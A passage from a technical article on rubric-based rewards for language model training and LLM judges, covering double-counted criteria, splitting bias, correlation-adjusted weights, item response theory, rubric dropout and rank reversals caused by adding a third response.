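Dividing a rubric into several groups also gives the policy more to learn from than using a single group. When the researchers merged each medical rubric into one group, appropriateness stayed at 36.9 but coverage fell to 33.5. In about two thirds of cases, all eight responses to a prompt then got the same reward, so GRPO had no reward differences to learn from.

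## When several criteria count the same merit

A minor merit can also outweigh an essential one because the rubric counts it more than once. In the Canberra rubric, Answer B earns credit for being clearly organised (C3) and again for being easy to follow (C4). If someone merges these two criteria and gives the resulting four criteria equal weights, Answers A and B tie at 0.5 each. If the merged criterion keeps the combined weight of 0.4, however, B still wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

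### Overlap and correlation

Double-counting happens when two criteria mean the same thing. For example, "clearly organised" and "well structured" describe the same merit, so adding both scores gives that merit twice its intended weight.

A rubric also counts the same merit twice when it scores both a means and the end it serves. The Canberra rubric does this if organisation matters only because it makes an answer easy to follow. Decision analysts therefore try to leave means out of the total. Counting them also penalises answers that reach the end another way. A one-sentence answer about Canberra is easy to follow with almost no organisation, but it would score below a longer one with headings.

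Scoring two separate merits isn't double-counting, even if they tend to occur together. When an answer names Canberra (C1) and gives a detailed reason for the choice (C2), the user benefits from both, so the sum should count both in full.

An analyst can't distinguish these cases from scores alone, since C1 and C2 might be as strongly correlated as C3 and C4. The analyst has to ask what one criterion is worth while the other stays fixed. If the user wouldn't value the better organised of two answers that are equally easy to follow more highly, C3 should go. But if two answers both name Canberra, nearly everyone would say the one with a detailed reason is worth more. The overlap can also be partial. Organisation might help a reader find a detail again later, in which case C3 should keep a small weight for that benefit alone.

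### More parts, more weight

People tend to give a merit more weight when a list breaks it into parts. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the attributes of three objectives. The list spelled out the objectives in three, four, five or six attributes, and people gave significantly more weight to the objectives it split into more attributes. This "splitting bias" appeared with several weighting methods, though it was somewhat weaker with those that derived the weights from overall judgments. Weber and colleagues suggest that spelling out an attribute makes it more salient and easier to think of.

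*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007) has a different explanation. People start by dividing the weight equally and then adjust too little towards what they actually value. With $n$ criteria in the list and true weights $w_i$, a simple formula for this idea is

$$\tilde w_i=\frac{1-a}{n}+a\,w_i$$

where $\tilde w_i$ is the stated weight and $a$ runs from 0 for no adjustment to 1 for full adjustment.

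Suppose someone's true weights are 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for presentation, but when asked for weights they start from equal ones and adjust only halfway toward their true ones. With two criteria, they state 0.6 and 0.4. If the list splits presentation into three criteria with true weights of 0.1 each, they state 0.475 for accuracy and 0.175 for each part of presentation. Presentation now totals 0.525 and outweighs accuracy, although the person's values haven't changed.

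With equal weights, the extreme case ($a=0$), the same division raises presentation's share of the weight from 0.5 to 0.75. Importance classes have the same weakness. Under the values that Gunjal and colleagues set by hand, one "important" criterion counts 0.7 and three important parts count 2.1, unless the model labels the parts lower than it would have labeled the whole. A judge can avoid much of this inflation by first weighting presentation as a whole against accuracy and then dividing presentation's share among its parts.

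Nobody appears to have published a test of splitting bias in language models, but one would be easy to run. A researcher could write a rubric with two criteria, "is accurate" and "is clearly presented", and a second version that replaces "is clearly presented" with "puts the steps in order", "defines its terms" and "uses short sentences". A model would divide 100 points among the criteria in each version many times, in a new conversation each time and with the criteria in random order. The model shows the bias if the three presentation criteria together get more points than "is clearly presented" did. Repeating the test with accuracy divided instead would show whether the effect depends on the splitting or on the subject.

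A further version could list the three parts under "is clearly presented" but ask for only one weight. If presentation still gains weight, a likely cause is that listing the parts makes it more salient. If it gains weight only when the model weights each part separately, the model is probably starting by giving every criterion an equal share. People would first have to confirm that the three parts together mean the same as "is clearly presented", because a part that adds a new merit deserves extra weight.

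### Weights that discount correlated criteria

Some methods split criteria on purpose. On JudgeBench, the full method of Shen and colleagues splits criteria and so expands the average rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20. If every criterion has equal weight, a merit that is split across several criteria can count for more, so the researchers also give less weight to criteria whose scores are correlated.

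Their argument starts from an upper bound on the probability that the weighted total picks the wrong response:

$$\Pr(\text{error})\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{2\,w^\top\Sigma\,w}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ lists each criterion's edge, which is how much more often it favours the better response than the worse one. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's errors, where an error is the part of a criterion's vote that the true preference doesn't explain. The bound is low when the weighted edges are large and the errors tend to cancel out.

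Correlated errors cancel less. If $m$ criteria have equal weights, edges and error variances, and every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth as much in the bound as

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent criteria. With a correlation of 0.5, ten criteria are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two.

The bound is useful for comparing weights, but it is a poor guide to the actual error rate. For five independent criteria that are each right 70% of the time, the bound is 62%, while a majority vote is wrong only 16% of the time.

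The weights that minimise the bound are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Estimating $\mu$ takes responses with known preferences, which a judge that has just written a rubric doesn't have. Shen and colleagues instead use

$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf 1$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. In effect, this transforms the scores into uncorrelated ones with equal variance and then weights those equally. The derivation assumes that, after the transformation, there is no reason to expect a larger edge in one place than in another.

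Suppose two criteria have a correlation of 0.9, a third is independent of both, and all three have a variance of 1. The table shows the weights relative to the third criterion.

| Method | Each of the pair | Pair together | Third criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Inverse square root, $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf 1$ | 0.725 | 1.45 | 1 |
| Full inverse, $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1$ | 0.526 | 1.05 | 1 |

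The inverse square root removes only part of the double-counting. As the correlation approaches 1, the pair's total weight falls to 1.41, whereas the full inverse lowers it to 1. With the inverse square root, $r$ perfect copies of a criterion have a total weight of $\sqrt r$, so nine copies still triple a merit's influence.

If C3 and C4 are the correlated pair in the Canberra rubric, Answer A scores 2 and Answer B scores 2.45, so the wrong answer still wins. Merging the two criteria would have produced a tie.

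Weights can also turn negative. If two graded criteria have variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of 1.9, the formula gives them weights of 1.75 and −0.18, so a better score on the second one lowers the total. Two yes-or-no criteria can't produce a negative weight, because their covariance never exceeds the smaller variance, but a larger set can. For example, suppose half of the responses meet each of five independent criteria, and a response meets a sixth whenever it meets at least three of those five. If the formula uses correlations, the sixth gets a weight of −0.34. A general criterion such as "explains the choice well" could therefore count against an answer if the rubric also lists the qualities that make up a good explanation.

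### Estimating the correlations

The appendix to the paper estimates $\Sigma$ from unlabelled responses as

$$\hat\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N x_n x_n^\top$$

where $x_n$ contains the scores of response $n$ on every criterion, measured from their means. This is not quite the matrix in the bound, which covers only errors. Criteria also agree with each other when they are right, and the estimate treats that agreement as redundancy.

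Suppose two criteria each favour the better response 90% of the time, a third does so 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Because the two accurate criteria usually agree, their votes have a correlation of 0.64. If the covariance of the votes replaces $\Sigma$, the formula gives each accurate criterion a weight of 0.73 and the weak one 0.90, but the weights that minimise the bound give each accurate criterion more than ten times the weight of the weak one.

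Near-duplicate criteria also make the inverse square root hard to estimate. The appendix uses the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ to bound how much an error in $\hat\Sigma$ can grow in that estimate. For two unit-variance criteria with a correlation of 0.9, that eigenvalue is 0.1, and the error can grow about 16-fold. At a correlation of 0.99, it can grow 500-fold. With 20 criteria and only eight responses, the estimated matrix has no inverse. It also has no inverse if every response meets the same criterion, because that criterion then has no variance. The derivation assumes an invertible matrix, so a developer would need many responses or a correction such as adding a small constant to each variance.

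### What the discount adds

Shen and colleagues compared three ways of weighting the criteria that their full method produces. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the label.

| Weights | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Stated by the model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
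| Correlation-adjusted | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Correlation-adjusted weights did best in all four cases, but weights stated by the model gave more than half of the gain without using correlations. With GPT-4o on JudgeBench, correlation-adjusted weights led stated weights by 0.9 points, or about three of the 350 pairs. The 1.1-point lead on PPE is more convincing because it covers about 110 of 10,200 pairs. *Not All Criteria Matter* later found that pairwise weights did better than correlation-adjusted ones.

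A test of when to stop splitting gives better evidence for the discount. The method normally stops after rejecting 15 proposed criteria as redundant or misaligned. When the researchers raised the limit to 20, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights and from 72.4% to 67.1% with stated weights. With correlation-adjusted weights, accuracy barely changed, from 73.3% to 73.1%. The extra criteria probably repeated merits that the rubric already covered.

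The discount also helped in training. On BiGGen Bench, a test of general assistant skills, Qwen3-4B scored 77.9% before training. After training, it scored 80.6% with stated weights, 81.3% with equal weights and 82.8% with correlation-adjusted weights. Llama 3.1-8B also did worst with stated weights (68.0%), slightly better with equal weights (68.6%) and best with correlation-adjusted weights (71.1%).

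### Evidence and value

Discounting correlated criteria makes sense when they matter only as evidence of something else. Suppose a judge can't tell whether a proof is correct and relies on signs such as consistent notation and a worked special case. If both signs tend to mislead the judge about the same proofs, the second adds little information and should count for less.

When the criteria are things the user wants, their correlation across responses doesn't affect their value. A patient who needs both the right dose and the right warning gets two benefits from an answer with both, however often the two occur together. Discounting correlated criteria can even favour a worse answer. If C1 and C2 in the Canberra rubric are as strongly correlated as C3 and C4, the inverse square root gives Answer A 1.45 points and Answer B 2.45. B still leads by one point, but the total weight has fallen from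 5 to 3.9, so that lead is a larger share of the total.

Shen and colleagues' bound treats every criterion as evidence about which response is better, which suits a judge whose task is to predict a label. The bound reflects what people value through the edges, since a merit they care about more should predict their preferences better, but the label-free weights omit the edges. During training, the policy may also learn to deliver one of two correlated merits without the other. A discount based on older responses would then understate the credit the policy should get for delivering both.

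Criteria can be highly correlated even when an expert has designed them to be distinct. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) had former consultants grade 210 reports by three AI research agents on data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution precision and format. A senior consultant had reviewed the criteria to prevent overlap, but the correlations between them still ranged from 0.45 (data integrity and format) to 0.74 (data integrity and execution precision), with a mean of about 0.60.

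Asthana and colleagues conclude that the five criteria probably reflect two or three underlying factors, but that each is still informative. Among reports that passed at least 80% of a separate set of factual checks, 12 fell short on exactly one criterion: execution precision in five cases, data integrity in four and format in three. Dropping any of these three criteria would have hidden some failures.

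The case for keeping analytical rigour and relevance is weaker, because neither was ever the only criterion a report failed. The case rests on their correlation with whether a report was good enough to accept, but a redundant criterion would also correlate with acceptance. The study also defines acceptance partly by the average of the five scores, so some correlation is inevitable.

Applying the inverse square root to these correlations would give format about a fifth more weight than execution precision, because format is the least correlated with the other criteria. Yet execution precision had the strongest correlation with acceptance, and a consulting client would probably rather have correct calculations than a polished layout.

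### Halo effects

The person or model judging can also cause scores to be correlated. In a halo effect, a judge forms one overall impression of a response and lets it influence every score. A judge that likes Answer B's cheerful prose may also rate its organisation too highly.

Even when the criteria are entirely distinct, their sum counts the judge's impression once for each criterion. Suppose five graded criteria measure independent merits with a variance of 1 each, and the judge's impression, also with a variance of 1, shifts all five scores by the same amount. Each pair of scores then has a correlation of 0.5. The merits contribute 5 to the variance of the total, while the impression contributes $5^2=25$. The impression accounts for half of the variation in each score but 83% of the variation in the total, so adding more criteria increases its influence.

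Correlation-adjusted weights can't correct this, because they stay equal when every pair of criteria is equally correlated. Removing duplicates doesn't help either. Scoring each criterion in a separate call, as Rao and Callison-Burch recommend, prevents the judge from seeing its other scores, but the judge still reads the whole response every time.

In the consulting study, one expert gave all five scores for each report, so a halo effect may have raised the correlations. Real differences in quality probably also explain much of the correlations, since a report's average score correlated at 0.80 with the share of factual checks it passed.

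Editing a response can expose a halo effect directly. If someone replaces "Canberra" with "Sydney" in an answer about Australia's capital and changes nothing else, the friendliness score should stay the same. If it drops, the factual error has affected the score for tone. Using a separate judge for each criterion is another test. If accuracy and style have a correlation of 0.6 when one judge scores both, but 0.3 when different judges score them, much of the original correlation probably came from the judge. Some of the difference could come from the two judges interpreting the criteria differently.

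### Criteria as evidence of one hidden quality

Item response theory, which test designers use to estimate ability from exam answers, treats correlation between items as useful. Students who answer one algebra question correctly tend to answer others correctly, and the theory attributes this to a shared ability. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply the idea to rubrics. They assume that each response has a hidden quality $z$ and that it meets criterion $j$ with probability

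$$\Pr(s_j=1\mid z)=\Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination $a_j$ measures how sharply the criterion separates better responses from worse ones.

A small network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the wording of the criterion, and keeps learning as the policy changes. A program then assumes that most responses are close to average, finds the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts on a response, and uses that value as the reward. A criterion's influence therefore depends on how much its verdict reveals about quality, and nobody has to state how much it matters.

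The share of criteria that Qwen3.5-4B met was 1.7 points higher after training with this reward than with the usual weighted sum, averaged over four datasets. The method made almost no difference for two other models, which scored 0.2 points lower and 0.1 points higher than they did with the weighted sum. Each result comes from a single training run.

The theory assumes that verdicts are independent once the quality is known. Near-duplicates violate this, because the second copy repeats the first one's errors and the formula counts it as fresh evidence. Yazdani and colleagues checked how often this happens and found that the fitted quality explained 72.8% to 85.3% of the dependence between pairs of criteria. The share of pairs with leftover redundancy was 3.4 to 11.9 points above chance among the most similarly worded pairs, and within 0.7 points of chance among the least similar. Most of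 the correlation in these rubrics therefore fits a single shared quality, and what looks like double-counting is concentrated among criteria with similar wording.

That shared quality may not be what users want. If a halo effect raises every score of a polished answer, the model can't separate polish from merit and will give credit for polish. Similarly, three of the five Canberra criteria concern style, so the quality that best explains the verdicts might be good style, and naming the right city would count only as weak evidence of it. The method is meant for rubrics in which every criterion is evidence of the same quality, and Yazdani and colleagues suggest using several hidden qualities where a rubric involves trade-offs.

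### When repetition might signal importance

*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues against removing near-duplicate criteria. Its method has one model write criteria in five roles: a user, a subject expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. In each role, the model proposes three to seven criteria and gives each a weight from 1 to 3. A program pools the criteria and removes one only if its text exactly matches an earlier one.

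They give two reasons for not merging overlapping criteria. Having a model decide which criteria overlap would add another judgment that could be biased. And if several roles independently propose similar criteria, that agreement may suggest the criteria matter, so merging them would give them too little weight.

One of their rubrics is for a request to analyse the investment strategy and history of every company listed on the NASDAQ stock exchange. One criterion requires the answer to acknowledge that covering every company is impractical, and another requires it to acknowledge when a request is too broad or infeasible. Each has a weight of 3, so the same merit gets 6 of the rubric's 25 points. That total depends on how many times the model happened to write the requirement down, though it may be about right, since a good answer has to start by narrowing the request.

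Agreement is strong evidence of importance only if the sources are independent, and all five roles are the same model with different instructions. The user, educator and linguist lists may all include clear language because the model usually includes it, while only the subject expert's list includes the one fact on which the answer depends. Removing only exact matches also fits poorly with treating agreement as evidence of importance, because "names Canberra" counts once if all five roles use the same words but five times if each role words it differently.

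The method does improve accuracy. With GPT-OSS-120B, it scored 74.8% on JudgeBench, compared with 67.8% for a rubric that the model wrote in a single role after seeing a sample response. In training, it beat the best single-role method by 1.7 points on BiGGen Bench and 3.4 points on HealthBench-Hard. These gains don't show whether repetition helps, because five roles also cover merits that one role misses. A developer could keep any benefit of repetition without letting chance differences in wording affect the weights by merging similar criteria, recording how many roles proposed each one, and using that count as one factor in its weight.

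### Leaving out near-copies together

It is easier to find criteria with similar wording than to tell whether they count the same merit. Aich and colleagues measured redundancy by the similarity between criteria with nearly matching texts. Of the defects they planted, only duplicates changed this measure. Because similar wording does not always mean the same merit, a person or a model still has to check what each criterion adds.

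*Rubric Dropout* keeps every criterion but sometimes leaves similar ones out of the reward together. When the method drops criteria independently, a near-copy often remains and rewards the same behaviour. If three criteria express one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time. The block version groups similar criteria in advance and drops whole groups, so the requirement is absent from the reward in about half of the training steps.

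One medical rubric in the training data shows how repetitive criteria can be. The rubric is for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. A program sorted its 16 criteria into five groups. Three of the groups, with ten criteria in total, cover the name of the condition and various age limits. Four other criteria cover the anatomy behind the injury, including one that requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Only two require the response to be brief and stay on the age range. If all the criteria had equal weight, the anatomy, which the question didn't call for, would count twice as much as brevity and focus.

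The grouping is imperfect. In a rubric about rolling a die, one group contains the criteria that 5 is the only multiple of 5 and that the odd outcomes are 1, 3 and 5. These are separate parts of the solution, and merging them would make it impossible to credit each one separately. Dropping them together does less harm, since both return at later steps.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded their answers to other prompts. Without dropout, the largest model averaged 50.4% on science questions late in training. Dropping about half of the criteria independently raised this to 57.4%, and dropping them in blocks added another 1.5 points. Across both subjects and all three sizes, models trained with block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than those trained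 with independent dropout, and the share of criteria that the training judge accepted but the stronger judge rejected was 1.3 to 3.4 points lower.

Most of these comparisons rest on one run of each method. For the middle-sized model on medical prompts, the researchers ran each method twice. Blocks beat independent dropout by 25.9% to 23.1% in the later comparison but lost by 25.1% to 26.2% in the earlier one. The two runs of independent dropout differed by 3.1 points, more than any of the reported gains from blocks, although the reported results favored blocks in all six settings.

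Block dropout, like independent dropout, leaves the relative influence of the criteria unchanged on average, so a requirement with three copies still counts three times. Correcting that requires merging the copies or dividing one weight among them.

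## When a third response changes the order of two others

Adding a near-copy of the leading response can also move the runner-up ahead of the leader, even though neither of those two responses has changed. This is one kind of rank reversal.

A judge that compares responses two at a time may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so that no ranking fits its verdicts. This fault, called a cycle, is different from a third response changing the order of two others, because each comparison involves only two responses and a third can't have influenced it. Random rescoring is also different, because the judge reads exactly the same responses twice and scores them differently.

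Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues explain in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) why a test for cycles can miss random rescoring. A program that shuffles the candidates at random and answers every comparison according to that shuffle never produces a cycle, but its ranking changes with each run. Another program could give the same contradictory answers every time. When three models ranked households in need of housing and patients in an emergency department, Llama's comparisons contained the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable from run to run.

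To demonstrate a rank reversal, an experimenter has to change the set of responses and show that two responses that appear in both sets switch places more often than they do when the judge evaluates the original set again.

### A copy that changes the winner

The best-known example concerns AHP, which can use pairwise comparisons to score options as well as to derive weights. In its original form, the options' scores on each criterion add up to 1. *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (Belton and Gear, 1983) showed that adding a copy of the winning option can make the original winner lose.

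Options A, B and C have scores in the ratio 1:9:1 on the first of three equally weighted criteria, 9:1:1 on the second and 8:9:1 on the third. Dividing each score by the total for its criterion gives the upper half of the table. The lower half adds a fourth option identical to B.

| | A | B | C | Copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 | |
| Criterion 2 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 | |
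| Criterion 3 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 | |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.08 | |
| Criterion 1, with the copy | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Criterion 2, with the copy | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Criterion 3, with the copy | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Average, with the copy | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

Without the copy of B, B beats A by 0.47 to 0.45. With it, A beats B by 0.37 to 0.29. The copy takes a large share of the score on criterion 1, where B is strong, which cuts B's lead over A on that criterion from 0.73 to 0.40. On criterion 2, where B is weak, A's lead over B only falls from 0.73 to 0.67. Each criterion still has a weight of one third, but a response that is nine times as good as the other now gets a much larger lead on criterion 2 than on criterion 1.

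### Flaw or legitimate preference

Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, calls the rankings that AHP produces arbitrary and blames the assumption that people can weight the criteria independently of how the options score on them. Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, argue that linking the weights to the way AHP scales the scores prevents reversals. The same reasoning applies to swings, since a criterion's weight has to change when its scale does.

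Belton and Gear proposed a link of this kind, which Peng, Liu and colleagues describe in *Discussion for the Belton-Gear Normalization of Analytic Hierarchy Process*. The best option on each criterion scores 1. When a new option changes the scale, the weights also change, so that the criteria still contribute to an existing option's total in the same proportions. Applying this principle to the lower half of the table gives weights of 0.41, 0.25 and 0.34. B then beats A by 0.32 to 0.31, the same ratio as before the copy was added.

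Thomas Saaty, who invented AHP, held that some reversals are legitimate. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, retell a story about a woman choosing between two hats. She slightly prefers the first until the clerk finds another just like it. She may then buy the second, to avoid meeting someone in the same hat. They defend the original scaling, which they call the distributive mode, for choices where uniqueness matters.

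Where it doesn't matter, they recommend the "ideal" mode, which divides every score by the best score on that criterion. In Belton and Gear's example, this gives B an average of 0.70 and A an average of 0.67, with or without the copy of B, because a copy can't raise the best score.

A new option that beats B on a criterion can raise the best score for that criterion. Suppose a fourth option is twice as good as B on criterion 1 and as poor as C on the other two. If a program divides by the new best scores, A overtakes B by 0.65 to 0.54, although the new option gets only 0.41. Saaty and colleagues avoid this by still dividing by the original best scores, so a new option can score above 1 on a criterion. B then stays ahead of A, and the new option comes first with 0.74.

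The hat story does little to justify an AI judge that reverses its ranking of two answers when a third is added. The woman cares how many such hats exist, but someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets one answer, and that answer is no worse if the policy also wrote a near-copy of it. Variety does matter if a developer wants to show several answers or keep the policy from repeating itself. The developer can then reward variety explicitly, after scoring quality, instead of letting it affect the scores through the scale.

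### When reversal is impossible

Suppose the criteria and weights are fixed and the judge scores each response separately. The difference between the totals of X and Y is then

$$S(X)-S(Y)=\sum_i w_i\,\big(s_i(X)-s_i(Y)\big)$$

This formula uses no information about a third response Z, so Z can't affect the order of the other two. Saaty and colleagues also accept that, in the ideal mode, rating options one at a time always preserves their rank.

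Noise can still make X and Y switch places. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings per response from 12 judge models and found the ratings inconsistent. A developer can keep this noise from looking like a reversal by storing the scores of X and Y and reusing them when Z arrives.

A reversal becomes possible again if the criteria, the weights, the score scale or the judge's reading of X and Y depends on the other responses. Published systems include examples of each.

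### Criteria and weights that depend on other responses

Shen and colleagues' method drafts the rubric from eight sample responses and splits any criterion that more than two of them meet, so one sample can determine whether the rubric counts a merit once or several times.

With equal weights, the original Canberra rubric puts Answer B ahead of Answer A by three criteria to two. Suppose exactly two of the eight samples give a detailed reason for the choice of Canberra, so C2 stays whole. If another sample is replaced with one that also gives a detailed reason, the model has to split C2. The new criteria might separately cover the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne, the compromise between them and the founding of the new city. If A meets all three and the other criteria stay whole, A now beats B by four to three. The right answer wins, but only because a sample unrelated to A or B changed.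 A different replacement might have led the model to split C5 instead, increasing B's lead.

A third response can reverse the order of two others only while the model is writing the rubric. Once the rubric and weights are fixed, a developer can use them to score any number of responses without risking a reversal. The risk is higher with DeepSeek-GRM, because it writes new principles for every set of responses it scores.

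Weights can depend on the group in the same way. Shen and colleagues compute correlation-adjusted weights from the scores of unlabelled responses, so replacing one response changes every estimated correlation that involves its scores. The effect is small if the sample is large and the developer estimates the weights only once.

Huang and colleagues give more weight to criteria that the policy seldom meets, and a third response can change these weights more sharply. In a simplified version with three responses, a criterion's weight is the square of the share of responses that fail it. X meets only criterion 1, and Y meets only criterion 2. If Z meets only criterion 1, criterion 2 gets four times the weight of criterion 1 and Y wins. If Z meets only criterion 2, criterion 1 gets four times the weight of criterion 2 and X wins. As in Belton and Gear's example, the third response hurts the one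 it resembles.

### Scores rescaled within the group

Standardising a criterion means subtracting the group's mean from each score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. This puts criteria with different spreads on a common scale, but the scale depends on every response in the group.

Suppose a judge scores responses X, Y and Z on two equally weighted criteria. A program standardises the scores on each criterion, using the population standard deviation, and adds them up for each response. The second group differs from the first only in Z's score on criterion 2.

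| Group | Response | Raw scores | Standardised scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | 8 and 4 | 1.41 and −1.22 | 0.19 |
| First | Y | 5 and 6 | −0.71 and 1.22 | 0.52 |
| First | Z | 5 and 5 | −0.71 and 0.00 | −0.71 |
| Second | X | 8 and 4 | 1.41 and 0.27 | 1.68 |
| Second | Y | 5 and 6 | −0.71 and 1.07 | 0.36 |
| Second | Z | 5 and 0 | −0.71 and −1.34 | −2.04 |

Y leads X in the first group, and X leads Y in the second, although Z comes last both times. X is 3 points better on criterion 1 and Y is 2 points better on criterion 2, so X's lead is

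$$\frac{3}{\sigma_1}-\frac{2}{\sigma_2}$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the two criteria. When Z's second score falls to 0, $\sigma_2$ rises from 0.82 to 2.49, so each point on criterion 2 counts for only a third as much as before.

Ordinary GRPO can't cause this reversal, because it standardises only the total. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's totals, the difference between two advantages is

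$$\hat A(X)-\hat A(Y)=\frac{S(X)-S(Y)}{\sigma}$$

Since $\sigma$ is positive, the response with the higher total always gets the higher advantage. X has 12 points and Y has 11 in both groups, so X's advantage is higher in both. But Z still affects training, because Y's advantage is 0 in the first group and 0.54 in the second. Training therefore encourages Y only in the second group, where Z is very bad.

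*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes standardising each reward separately. The NVIDIA researchers argue that GRPO discards information when there are several rewards. Suppose there are two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, and one response earns neither. GRPO gives the other response an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO adds up the separately standardised rewards, which gives 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. Developers can weight the rewards in this sum, and GDPO then rescales the sums across the whole training batch. The rescaling doesn't change their order, so GDPO would reverse X and Y just as in the table.

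The method raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, by up to 6.3% for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and 2.3% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. These experiments used two or three rewards, such as correctness and length. A rubric has more criteria, and most are yes-or-no, so a single response can shift the standard deviations substantially.

If 15 of 16 responses to a prompt meet a criterion, its standard deviation is 0.24, so meeting it is worth 1/0.24, or about 4.1. Meeting a criterion that half of them meet is worth 2. Suppose response X meets the first criterion and response Y is the only one that fails it, but Y meets two other criteria that X fails, each met by half the responses. X leads by 4.1 to 4.0. If a third response also fails the first criterion, meeting it is worth only 3.0, and Y leads by 4.0 to 3.0.

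*APE* (2026), a system that improves prompts for image generators, uses GDPO with a vision-language model that scores separate test points. This kind of reversal could therefore happen during its training, although nobody appears to have measured how often it does.

Fan and colleagues' method for limiting extreme scores also depends on the group, because a program finds new limits for every set of responses. Suppose X scores 9 and 1 on two criteria, and Y scores 4 and 5. If a third response, Z, is a copy of X, the limits are 1 and 9, no score changes, and X leads by 10 to 9. If Z's first score is 5 instead of 9, the upper limit falls to 5. X's 9 then counts as a 5, and Y leads by 9 to 6.

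Fan and colleagues compare their method with RLVR², which keeps only the order of the responses on each criterion and estimates each response's value from its wins, ties and losses. A response's value therefore depends on which others it is compared with.

A method that allows reversals can still be more accurate on average. Fan and colleagues' limits were, probably because the other responses show how the judge uses its scale. But within a given group, the ranking of X and Y can depend on Z.

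### Responses judged side by side

When a judge reads several responses in one prompt, a third response can influence its verdict on the other two, even if the rubric and weights are fixed. The closest direct evidence comes from judges without a rubric. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 200 prompts from eight models, including several pairs of closely related ones. Four judges picked the best of two or three answers, making 138,400 judgments in total.

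The researchers looked at sets containing an answer S, an answer T from an unrelated model, and a third answer. The third answer came either from a close relative of the model that wrote S or from a model of similar strength unrelated to either. The relative's answer took votes mainly from S. Pooled over prompts, it raised the log-odds of choosing T over S by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16) compared with the unrelated model's answer. If S and T were otherwise equally popular, T would then win 52.5% of the choices between them.

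Pooling across prompts may exaggerate the effect on a single judgment. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, which can shift the pooled odds even if no judge changes its view of S and T on any prompt. Within prompts, the average shift was only 0.03, with an interval that includes zero (−0.03 to 0.09), though GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 each showed a clear shift of 0.12. Bakshi and colleagues report changes in odds but not how often two answers switched places.

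In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran a larger test on Jev, a commercial model that classifies text by giving a probability for each option on a list. They offered it the right label for a text and the strongest wrong label, then added a third label. After random variation of 0.15 to 0.17 was removed, the typical shift in the log-odds between the first two labels was 0.20 to 0.52 on the two main sets of texts.

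On questions to a bank, the top choice changed in 5% to 6% of cases when the added label was ordinary, and in 15% when it was a paraphrase of the wrong label. Not all of these changes are rank reversals, because the paraphrase itself could become the top choice. Random variation probably also caused some of them.

Rajput and colleagues almost eliminated the dependence by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label. The typical shift then fell below 0.02, but the model picked the right label 8.7 points less often. Seeing the options together evidently helped it tell them apart. A rubric judge might face the same trade-off, although comparing options probably helps less in deciding whether an answer names Canberra than in choosing between similar labels.

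People also show a decoy effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than one rival, but not clearly worse than the other, makes the first rival more popular. For an AI judge, the decoy could be a copy of a detailed answer with an error added. In Jev's results, adding a label similar to the wrong one drew probability away from the wrong one, which is the opposite of a decoy effect. But a similar label isn't necessarily a worse one, so this is a weak test. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) tests decoys, but its language models choose between options rather than grade responses. No published experiment appears to test for a decoy effect in rubric judges.

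### Cycles and conflicting verdicts

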